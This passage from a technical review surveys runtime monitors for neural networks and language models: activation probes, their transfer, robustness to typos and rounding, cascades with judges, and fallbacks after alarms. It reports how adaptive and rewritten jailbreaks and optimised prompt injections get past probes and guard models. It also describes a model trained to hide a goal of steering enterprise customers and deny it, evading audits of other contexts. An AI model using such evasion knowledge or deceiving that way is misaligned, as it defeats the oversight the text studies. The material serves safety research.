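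McKenzie and colleagues found a small version of the same problem when they wrote difficult prompts by hand. A request for harassment instructions scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. Humour also sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes prompts.

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) tested more directly why some probes generalise better than others. Checkervarty trained probes to detect three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each target covered several kinds of conversation. For instruction-following, each kind involved a different way to fail, such as refusing without good reason, contradicting a document or inventing details. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others,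 first with generated conversations and then with examples from existing datasets.

| Target | AUROC on other kinds, generated texts | AUROC on other kinds, existing datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The instruction probes struggled because examples of one kind of failure helped little with another, not because each kind was hard to learn. With generated examples of the kind being tested, a probe typically made half of its eventual improvement after about 11 examples for instructions and 7 for the other two targets. Instruction probes needed about five times as many when the examples were a mixture of all the kinds. For high-stakes situations, a mixture worked about as well as matching examples.

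This fits the results of McKenzie and colleagues but does not independently confirm them, since Checkervarty reused four of their test collections. The subject of a conversation may also reveal a lot about its stakes, but it reveals much less about whether a reply is harmful, because three of the four collections for that target pair the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply. The study truncated conversations at 1,024 tokens, so its results do not apply to very long texts.

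Developers can use the same method before they have any user traffic. They list the kinds of conversation a probe should cover, generate examples of each, train the probe on one kind at a time, and test it on the others. If it does badly on those, it will probably miss kinds that are not on the list, much as the guard model in the MOOD benchmark missed insecure code after training on other failures.

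Probes may handle a change of language better than the distribution monitor that flagged harmless Swahili. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect whether an agent has encountered instructions planted by an attacker. Probes trained in one language worked well in a second. More training data narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar attack settings, though performance on the hardest unfamiliar ones improved more slowly at first.

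### Moving a probe to another model

The anchor method of Bakker and Louizos lets a probe trained on one model run on another, but the results vary widely by task and model. The method joins the activations of all layers before computing the angles to the anchor texts, which avoids matching layers between models.

The table gives averages over several models. For each new model, the researchers transferred to it the probe that had done best on the other models. The last column, calculated from the other columns, is the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that remained after the transfer.

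| Task | Probe trained on the new model | Moved probe | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers, MMLU (two choices) | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Correct answers, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Correctness of a mathematical solution | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |

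The loss is larger at a fixed false alarm rate. When 10% of safe replies triggered false alarms, the moved probes detected 63.5% of the unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts, compared with 82.0% for probes trained on the new model. On Toxic-chat, the moved probes detected 53.0%, compared with 65.9% for probes trained on the new model.

Safety probes transferred less reliably to model families that were not used to develop or select them. On Toxic-chat, the AUROC was 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B but only 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. On BeaverTails, it fell to 0.630 for Gemma and 0.575 for GPT-OSS, but these results are very uncertain because fewer than 5% of the models' replies were unsafe. Yet on GPT-OSS-20B, probes that predicted the correct answer to general-knowledge questions had an average AUROC of 0.944, so successful transfer on one task is weak evidence of successful transfer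 on another.

Probes also transferred poorly to models that were bad at the task. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. When a probe trained on the larger model was applied to the smaller one, the AUROC was 0.505, about the same as guessing. It is hard to use this pattern to predict which transfers will fail, because measuring how well the new model does the task requires the labelled examples that the method is meant to avoid needing.

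Changing the data can hurt a probe's performance as much as changing the model. Bakker and Louizos trained an anchored probe on BeaverTails, which contains curated prompts, and tested it on Toxic-chat, which contains real user conversations. Its AUROC was 0.702 on the same model and 0.651 on a new one. Training on Toxic-chat and testing on BeaverTails worked better, with AUROCs of 0.855 on the same model and 0.796 on a new one.

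Developers can also keep the probe on one small model and have that model read the texts that other models produce. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* tests this with Qwen3-8B and suggests it for closed models whose activations are unavailable. But the probe then uses only Qwen3-8B's activations, so it cannot detect anything that exists only in the other model's internal state.

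### A language model has no list of conditions to cover

Engineers use a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) to decide which conditions to test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation, and requires tests to cover at least every essential scenario in the original design.

Some ODDs are simple enough to check thoroughly. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, describes an ODD for images of a part. It limits the brightness of the image, the part's rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and its displacement (up to 5 millimetres). An engineer could divide the rotations into six ranges, the displacements into five and the brightness into four, then test all 120 combinations.

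Driving involves many more conditions. With ten conditions at five levels each, there are almost 10 million combinations, so engineers have to sample them. Experts may also leave out a condition that matters. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that ODDs become harder for experts to write as systems grow more complex, and proposes deriving them from recorded data instead. Even an incomplete ODD gives engineers a list to check their tests against.

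A general language model has no operational design domain (ODD), the list of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving vehicle in its context of use, including road layout, speed limits and weather, whereas safety work on the most capable AI models typically looks at dangers beyond any particular application. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, proposed extending ODDs to AI systems in general. A later version, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), argues that without an ODD, general models have too many possible applications for their risks to be feasibly evaluated. It recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

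That is feasible for a narrow application. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the example of a language model that counts how many times a coin is flipped in a story. Its ODD consists of texts with at most two flips, so anyone can check whether a text belongs. A bank could list the permitted subjects for its chatbot, but it would need another classifier to decide whether a message fits them. The bank also can't stop users from writing about other subjects, and those are the messages a misuse monitor is needed for.

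Developers of general models can still list some measurable conditions, such as text length, number of turns and language. The test sets of Kramár and colleagues cover part of such a list, though none combines very long texts with many turns. A request's purpose, disguise and wording have no natural scale that a developer could divide into ranges and sample.

Within one kind of input, sampling can estimate a monitor's miss rate as well for language models as for cars. Two of the Gemini probes missed none of what appear to be 231 long attacks. If those attacks were independent draws from one source, a developer could be 95% sure that such a probe misses less than 1.3% of attacks from that source, since 0.987^231 is about 5%. But each of those attacks was placed in one block among public code, so the developer has no estimate for an attack scattered through a novel until someone builds a test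 for it.

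## Do the monitors withstand noise and deliberate attack?

Accidental noise does little harm to probes that read many tokens, but deliberate attacks often get past both probes and text classifiers. Someone who copies a published jailbreak may not know which monitor is in use, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for prompts that this particular monitor misses. So a monitor can detect nearly all copied jailbreaks and still miss many adaptive attacks.

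### Typing errors

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how ordinary typing errors change a model's activations. In 100 prompts, they replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and ran the prompts through three small open models. At the mistyped token, the activation rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length hardly changed. By comparison, the final activations of two different prompts were typically about 35 degrees apart. Ten tokens after the error, however, less than 15% of the rotation remained.

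A rotation by an angle θ moves an activation of length R by a distance of

2R sin(θ/2),

and the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by at most the length of w times this distance. At 50 degrees, the activation moves by 85% of its own length. When the typo was ten tokens before the end of the message, the last activation rotated by only 4.7 degrees, or about 8% of its length. A typo is therefore most dangerous to a probe that reads only the mistyped token or one just after it.

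Many probes read only the last token of the user's message. David and colleagues trained a linear probe of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious requests, using prompts from 29 public datasets. They then added an average of 3.3 small errors, such as typos and wrong punctuation, to each test prompt, mostly near the end. At a 1% false alarm rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

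Probes that combined several tokens did much better. The table shows the percentage-point change in detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Probe | A few errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear, last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
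| Highest-scoring token for each head | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, so using a more powerful classifier there did not help. Averaging over the whole message reduces the effect of a few errors, but not of errors in every second word, which few people would make. Attention and maximum rules worked fairly well in both cases.

A developer who wants to keep a single-token probe can train it on prompts with random typing errors, which raised detection on mistyped prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%. Alternatively, the developer can add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activation at the end of that text, and discard the text before the model replies. A probe trained this way did better, detecting 99.3% of malicious prompts without errors and 98.7% of those with errors near the end. The extra text added less than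 4 milliseconds to a single request, and 71 to 135 milliseconds when the model processed 32 requests together.

Unfamiliar data lowered performance more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues left a dataset out of training and tested on it, the average AUROC of the five designs was only 0.81 to 0.92, even without errors in the prompts.

### Rounding errors

Computers round as they add, so the total can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The number of prompts that a model processes together, called the batch size, can change the order of its additions. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

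*Same Probe, Different Numbers* tests whether 768 probes, trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam, give the same verdicts at other batch sizes and numerical precisions. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. None of 201,960 verdicts changed when the numbers were 32-bit and only the batch size varied.

Verdicts on the model's replies were less stable, mainly because the replies themselves changed. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in 25% of replies. Across all the changes tested, 12.9% of verdicts at that token changed if the replies had diverged, compared with 0.15% if they had not.

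Most of these changes did not show up in average accuracy. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because about as many verdicts became correct as became incorrect. A service could therefore block a borderline reply on one attempt and allow it on the next, and an auditor who repeats a conversation may be unable to reproduce an alarm.

The paper recommends either using software whose results don't depend on the batch size or running the finished reply through the model again under fixed conditions before scoring it. Its tests used small models, batches of at most 16 and two fairly easy tasks. Probes for misuse have stricter thresholds and harder cases, so their classifications may change more often.

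Storing Gemma-3-4B's activations in a 16-bit format called fp16 failed because some were too large for it, and 80% of the stored data became invalid values, known as "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, such a value never counts as greater than a threshold, so a probe with an invalid score would never raise an alarm unless the software checked for invalid scores separately.

### Guaranteed silence and guaranteed detection

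For vehicle monitors, Cheng proved that small disturbances to the training data cannot cause an alarm if the monitor stores all the activations they could produce. This does not guarantee that the monitor will raise an alarm when the network's output is wrong. A monitor that never raises an alarm would also meet Cheng's guarantee, but it would miss every error.

An attacker can even benefit from a proof that the monitor will not raise an alarm when a training image is changed slightly. If a change within the proven limit makes the network give a wrong output for a training image, the monitor is certain to accept the altered image, because the proof covers every change within that limit, including harmful ones. Random changes this small may seldom cause an error, but an attacker would choose one that does.

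Widening the accepted region in any other way can also lower the detection rate. It adds activations that the monitor accepts and removes none, so with the same network the detection rate cannot rise. In the on-off monitor of Cheng and colleagues, the region widens as γ increases, where γ is the maximum number of neurons allowed to differ from a stored pattern. With 40 neurons, each stored pattern admits one pattern at γ = 0, 41 at γ = 1 and 821 at γ = 2. In a box monitor with 40 neurons, making every range 10% wider multiplies the volume of the box by 1.1^40, or about 45.

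A wider monitor accepts more activations, which helps an attacker only if some harmful input produces one of the additional ones. Cheng's wider monitor still detected unfamiliar scenes on the race track, but nobody had chosen those scenes to evade it, so the test does not show how it would perform under attack.

Other researchers have proved a limited form of guaranteed detection for image classifiers, in which low confidence serves as the alarm. They take an unusual image z and prove that

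confidence(z′) ≤ c for every image z′ within a distance ε of z.

If c is below the alarm threshold, no change of that size can make the image pass as normal. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports that training on one collection of unusual images gave such guarantees for other collections too. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) combined these guarantees with high accuracy on normal images. They also used better-adapted attacks to break two published defences that had no such proof. The method in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) works with any network design.

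These proofs don't cover an unusual image that the classifier labels as normal from the start. They are also hard to apply to text. A person can reword a request completely without changing its meaning, so the reworded versions won't all lie within a small distance of the original.

It may be impossible to guarantee in general that a monitor can learn to detect unusual inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that such detection is not learnable in some settings, though the conditions for these results may not always hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even when normal and unusual inputs do not overlap. Learning is difficult because a monitor's examples of normal inputs do not determine what unusual inputs will look like.

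### Attacks on the Gemini monitors

Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors on known jailbreaks and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to avoid detection. A model checked that the rewritten requests still led to harmful replies, so that monitors were not marked wrong for passing requests that had become harmless. In the table, the first two rows are probes and the others are language models that judge the text.

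| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Same design, highest single tokens | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 25.50% |

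Known jailbreaks made attacks easier for the selected probe to detect. It missed 8.58% of the plain attacks but only 2.41% of the jailbroken versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate hardly changed. Jailbreaks often have unusual wording, which may have raised the probe's score even though its training data contained no jailbreaks.

The selected probe missed about twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash did. Part of the gap probably arises because Flash raises alarms more readily, since it also flagged about twice as many harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the same share of those questions as the probe, and its miss rate on the attacks was only about nine percentage points lower. Scoring the same probe design by its highest single tokens instead of ten-token averages brought its miss rate close to Flash's but nearly doubled its false alarms on security questions. Another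 probe missed 3.94% of the rewritten attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long texts.

These attacks were only partly adaptive, because the rewriting model had one attempt at each request and no feedback from the monitor. If a user tried five versions, each with an independent 42% chance of passing the probe, the chance that at least one passed would be 94%. At Flash's miss rate, it would be 69%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why neither monitor can be relied on to stop a persistent attacker if the service ignores earlier alarms. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

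### Are activation monitors more robust than text classifiers?

In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that activation monitors withstood attacks better than text classifiers, whatever access the attacker had. It also found that the two made uncorrelated errors, and recommended using both. Later tests give some support to the finding about errors, but they do not support the claim that activation monitors generally withstand attacks better.

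*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compares a probe and a text classifier that detect instructions planted in a prompt. At a 5% false alarm rate, the probe at first detected all the attacks and the classifier detected 62.5%. When an attacker with full access to the model targeted the probe, the probe's detection rate fell to 47.5%, while the classifier's was 60%. An attack on one monitor may therefore leave the other almost unaffected. The classifier is not necessarily more robust, because nobody targeted it. Users of a commercial service usually cannot read the model's activations, so the probe's 47.5% is closer to a worst case.

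In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), a probe on a Llama model detected every attack of two kinds that were not optimised against the probe's score, but only 65% of attacks that were. A similar probe on a Mistral model detected none of the optimised attacks. In another test, the Llama probe detected every attack but also flagged every harmless text of the same form, so it did not distinguish between them.

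In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a probe and a guard model against two automated attackers. Both monitors protected Vicuna-7B, a weakly safeguarded model from 2023. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when each attacker adapted to the safeguard in place.

| Safeguard | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% |
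| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 that the first attacker aimed at it. It also blocked only 30 of 700 prompts aimed at other safeguards or at the unprotected model. An attacker may therefore get past a weak probe without knowing that it exists.

The guard model performed very well against the first attacker but hardly helped against the second, which made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. Testing only the first attacker would have led a developer to greatly overestimate the guard. Block rates can also overstate a monitor's benefit. On Llama-2, which refuses more requests, the probe blocked 48 of 100 attacks, but only one of those 48 had succeeded against the unprotected model.

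Adaptation does not require an outside attacker, since a model trained against a monitor can learn to misbehave without triggering it.

The case for combining probes with text classifiers is stronger. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared them on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to get information about weapons. Their probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did much better than either alone. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than those of two text classifiers. But because the attacks were recorded beforehand, nobody had adapted them to the combination.

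Combining monitors can help less than expected against an attacker who targets all of them at once. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards together, leaving out the guard model, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 47% estimated from separate tests of the six.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also paid people to attack their complete system, which combines a probe with a text classifier. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on an earlier system without probes. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The new system may well be more robust, but one discovery is too few to be sure, and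 the test does not separate the probe's contribution from the classifier's.

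## What should the system do after an alarm?

A monitor reduces errors only if the fallback makes fewer errors than the network on the flagged cases. In runway tests by Dario and colleagues, the three monitors together flagged 41% of the images, and the detector was wrong on 24% of those. If the aircraft ignored the detector on flagged images and used a second landing aid that failed on 10% of them, the overall error rate would fall from 20.2% to 14.6%. If the second aid failed on 30% of them, the overall error rate would rise to 22.7%.

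In general, if a monitor flags a share s of all cases, the network is wrong on a share v of those, and the fallback fails on a share q of them, then

change in error rate = s × (q − v).

This treats every failure as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. A robot that stops at every alarm avoids most damage but rarely finishes its work. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore introduced the availability cost, the measure used in the runway tests, to count lost performance separately. Their method requires engineers to state their safety assumptions, and they found that the choice of assumptions affects how good a monitor appears.

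### Cars and aircraft

After an alarm, a car can slow down, brake hard, hand control to the driver, or discard the suspicious output and rely on another sensor. Braking hard for an object that is not there may cause a rear-end collision, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs several seconds to take over. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it must be able to stop safely by itself. Discarding an output also has a drawback, because, as *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes, unnecessary interventions make perception less available.

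Safety standards leave the choice of fallback to the manufacturer, who has to justify it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a camera's neural network misses a pedestrian in an unusual pose. Manufacturers must look for the conditions that trigger such failures and reduce the risk. They can improve the system, restrict where and when it operates, or have it return control to the driver. A runtime monitor can help with the last two by detecting when to restrict operation or hand over control.

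ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components in road vehicles. Under it, monitoring is one possible safety measure within a wider design, and the manufacturer must argue that the whole design is safe enough. For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning is that applicants should monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain and outputs within their performance limits. The system should report deviations to its users. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, so there is normally someone to receive the alarm.

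Both automotive documents also use "monitoring" to mean the much slower process of collecting evidence from vehicles on the road to find hazards that the engineers missed. An alarm that comes too late to help one driver can still lead engineers to improve the network or narrow the operating domain.

### Steering a robot back

A tabletop robot arm usually has time for a more ambitious fallback. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRe, a method that returns a disturbed robot to a situation its policy can handle, then lets the policy continue. CoRe's monitor requires only successful runs, unlike SAFE, the classifier for robot failures, which requires failed runs for training. The monitor computes a Mahalanobis distance from the policy's last activation before the movement commands, averaged over eight random samples. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores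 in successful runs held back for calibration.

CoRe interrupts the robot only after three scores in a row above the threshold, or five in a row above 90% of it. If each ordinary score had an independent 5% chance of passing the threshold, the chance of three given scores all passing it would be 1 in 8,000. Successive scores are correlated, so the real chance is higher. The physical robot in the study computed a score every 0.8 seconds, so waiting for the third score delayed the interruption by 1.6 seconds. In a car that checks ten images a second, the delay would be only 0.2 seconds, during which the car would travel 5.6 metres at 100 kilometres an hour.

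After the alarm, CoRe searches its recording of the run for the latest moment from which the robot can resume without losing completed work. It then simulates what the policy would do from there, using artificial images built from earlier camera footage. The simulation ends just before the arm would touch anything, and the arm's position at that point becomes the target. Before moving the arm, CoRe also tests in simulation which displaced objects it has to put back.

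The researchers tested CoRe by changing the instruction partway through a task or by disturbing the robot or its surroundings, for example by knocking the arm or moving an object. The table gives success rates for the policy π0.5.

| Test | Policy alone | With CoRe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changed instructions, simulation | 35.5% | 92.7% |
| Physical disturbances, simulation | 43.5% | 88.2% |
| Both kinds, physical robot (100 runs) | 21% | 90% |

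In the second test, the researchers put objects back by editing the simulation. When they adjusted for how often the arm could have grasped those objects, the success rate was 81.9%. On the physical robot, the arm did all the work itself. Collisions and emergency stops ended 21 of the 100 runs without CoRe and 5 of the runs with it.

Most of the gain seems to come from returning to a familiar state, however the system chooses that state. In a comparison on changed instructions, resetting the whole scene to its starting position led to success in 88.5% of runs, compared with 90.7% for CoRe. But CoRe moved about half as many objects and needed fewer steps afterwards.

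CoRe raised no false alarms in 1,500 undisturbed runs. If those runs are independent, its false alarm rate is below 0.2% per run with 95% confidence. But the runs used the same five skills as the calibration data and some of the same random seeds, so some layouts may have appeared in both. On the physical robot, CoRe took a median of 9.7 seconds per planning cycle, which is acceptable for tabletop tasks but far too long in traffic.

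### Sending uncertain cases to a judge

For a language model, the fallback can be a closer look. In a cascade, a cheap monitor scores every input and an expensive one, the judge, examines only some of them. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a judge by giving the probe two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the score is at most τ₁, the system allows the prompt.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the judge decides.
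- If the score is at least τ₂, the system flags the prompt.

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for instance, a prompt that scores 0.05 passes, one that scores 0.97 raises an alarm, and one that scores 0.6 goes to the judge. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the judge, which costs more.

On the study's weighted error measure, the probe alone scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.04%. A cascade, in which the probe passes some inputs to Flash, had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. When Flash judged 8% of the inputs, the cascade's error was lower than that of either model alone. The cost figure and the 8% figure appear to come from different settings, because the probe costs almost nothing to run and judging 8% of inputs of similar length with Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as judging all of them. Beyond a certain point,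 sending more inputs to Flash increased the error, so the probe was more accurate than Flash on some of the inputs it classified with confidence.

The saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. They also drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which could make the best points look better than they are, though they consider this a minor problem because they varied only one parameter.

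In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first stage never refuses anything by itself, so it can raise more false alarms without annoying users. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and 95% of harmful ones. Of those it passes on, the second stage flags 2% of the harmless and 90% of the harmful. The system then blocks 0.1% of all harmless exchanges and 85.5% of all harmful ones.

Even a perfect judge cannot raise the detection rate in this example above 95%, because it never receives the other 5% of harmful exchanges. The lower threshold in the Gemini cascade, τ₁, sets the same kind of limit, because an attacker who can push a prompt's score below it only has to evade the probe.

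### Letting the model review its own conversation

Anthropic has added another layer, called self-assessment, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each reply, the system briefly instructs Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. Like a probe, self-assessment needs little extra compute because it reuses work the model has already done. The intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so the model only has to read the instruction and write a few more tokens.

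Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5, with a false alarm rate of 1%, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. The Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to computation, and that in a test of four model sizes, the detection rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

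The method did much worse when it blocked flagged conversations immediately, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Because a block shows attackers which request to rephrase, Anthropic runs the assessments in the background, where users cannot see them. Every night, the system groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with several serious flags to the safety team. This once revealed more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer involving child abuse.

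Grouping also makes a 1% false alarm rate much easier to tolerate. A customer with 100 harmless conversations would receive one false flag on average. If the flags were independent, only about one such customer in 290 would receive five or more. In practice, false flags are likely to cluster, because a security tester may have the same kind of suspicious-looking conversation all day. 凤凰网 reports that administrators can tell the model about authorised work of this kind so that the model doesn't flag it.

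Background review cannot undo an answer the user has already received. It suits misuse that requires many conversations, such as a large fraud operation, because the company can close the account before most of the harm occurs. If a single reply could help someone build a weapon, the company has to block that reply, even though the attacker learns something from the block.

### When acting on an alarm makes things worse

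Even an accurate alarm can lead to a worse result if the response disrupts work that was going well. Gao's audit of alarm policies did not measure the effects of intervening, but Gao cites an example from *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail its task. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

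Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic. Let r be the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). An agent that already does well has few failures to rescue and many successes to lose.

The researchers tested three agents on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The table compares success rates without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention.

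| Agent | HotPotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, nearly all the damage came from interventions at the agent's first or second step, when it was about to give a correct answer. After one interruption, the agent would often abandon that answer, start an unnecessary search and trigger further alarms. Qwen's success rate was 51% with the critic at its usual threshold and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random. No tested threshold restored Qwen's original success rate of 57%.

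The random result also raises doubts about the critic. Its AUROC comes from 1,372 steps in only 21 tasks, so it may overstate how well the critic recognises failures on new tasks. But a better critic would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise success on HotPotQA by 4 to 8 percentage points. Letting the agent finish two attempts and always picking the better one would add 7 to 11 points, but would require running every task twice.

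The formula applies to any monitor, although the critic read text rather than activations. It also helps explain CoRe's strong results. The disturbed robots failed most of their tasks, CoRe rescued most of those, and it never interrupted an undisturbed run. With d close to zero, intervention does more good than harm at almost any failure rate.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d before deployment by running about 50 tasks with and without intervention. In their ALFWorld trial, Qwen failed 89% of the tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%. With those values of r and d, intervention would help if the failure rate was above 82%, and the full test did show a small gain. But only about one run in ten succeeded without the critic, so the estimate of d rests on very few runs. If an agent rarely fails, 50 tasks may contain too few failures to estimate r.

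## Where does reading internal state fail even when the monitor is well built?

A carefully trained and calibrated monitor can still fail because the activations lack the relevant information, or because it has learned to detect something other than its target. Deception is especially hard to monitor because researchers often cannot tell whether a model's false statement was a lie.

### When the model and its monitor share a blind spot

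A probe can use only what the monitored model computes. If a perception network produces the same activation for a pedestrian in dark clothing as for an empty road, any monitor of that layer will score the two images the same and cannot raise an alarm for only one of them. Milder versions of this problem affected the image classifier that confused dogs with cats and the guard model in the MOOD benchmark.

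Language models also have gaps in their knowledge. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a model that answers a question about an event that happened after its training data end. The answer may be wrong, but they would not expect a detector to flag the error, because nothing inside the model contradicts the answer.

Safety engineers know this problem as common-cause failure: parts that should back each other up fail together because they share a weakness. A second pump does not protect a plant against a power cut if both pumps use the same supply. Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. If each of two parts fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures has a cause that affects both, the chance that both fail is about

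βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If two parts each fail in 1% of cases (p = 1%) and their failures have no shared causes, both fail in 1 case in 10,000. If a tenth of each part's failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), both fail in about 11 cases in 10,000. A probe shares every layer of the model it monitors up to the one it reads, so β could be large for errors that arise in those layers.

Engineers reduce common-cause failures by combining parts of different designs, which is an argument for adding a text monitor built from another model. But two models can have the same gap if their training was similar. *Telling FIBS* considers a company that has access only to models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions. The study assumes that such a model would not flag another's false answers. Probes on the models' activations separated clearly deceptive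 answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The assumption may be too pessimistic, though, because *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that asking a censored model to classify its own answer was a strong baseline for detecting lies.

A monitor can also work in one context and fail in another. *Telling FIBS* describes a model trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. With free-tier customers, it behaved like the original model. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, a probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the denials when free-tier customers asked about the same goal. The paper suggests that the hidden goal belongs to a persona that is inactive in free-tier conversations. An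 auditor who tested only those conversations would not discover that the model misleads enterprise customers.

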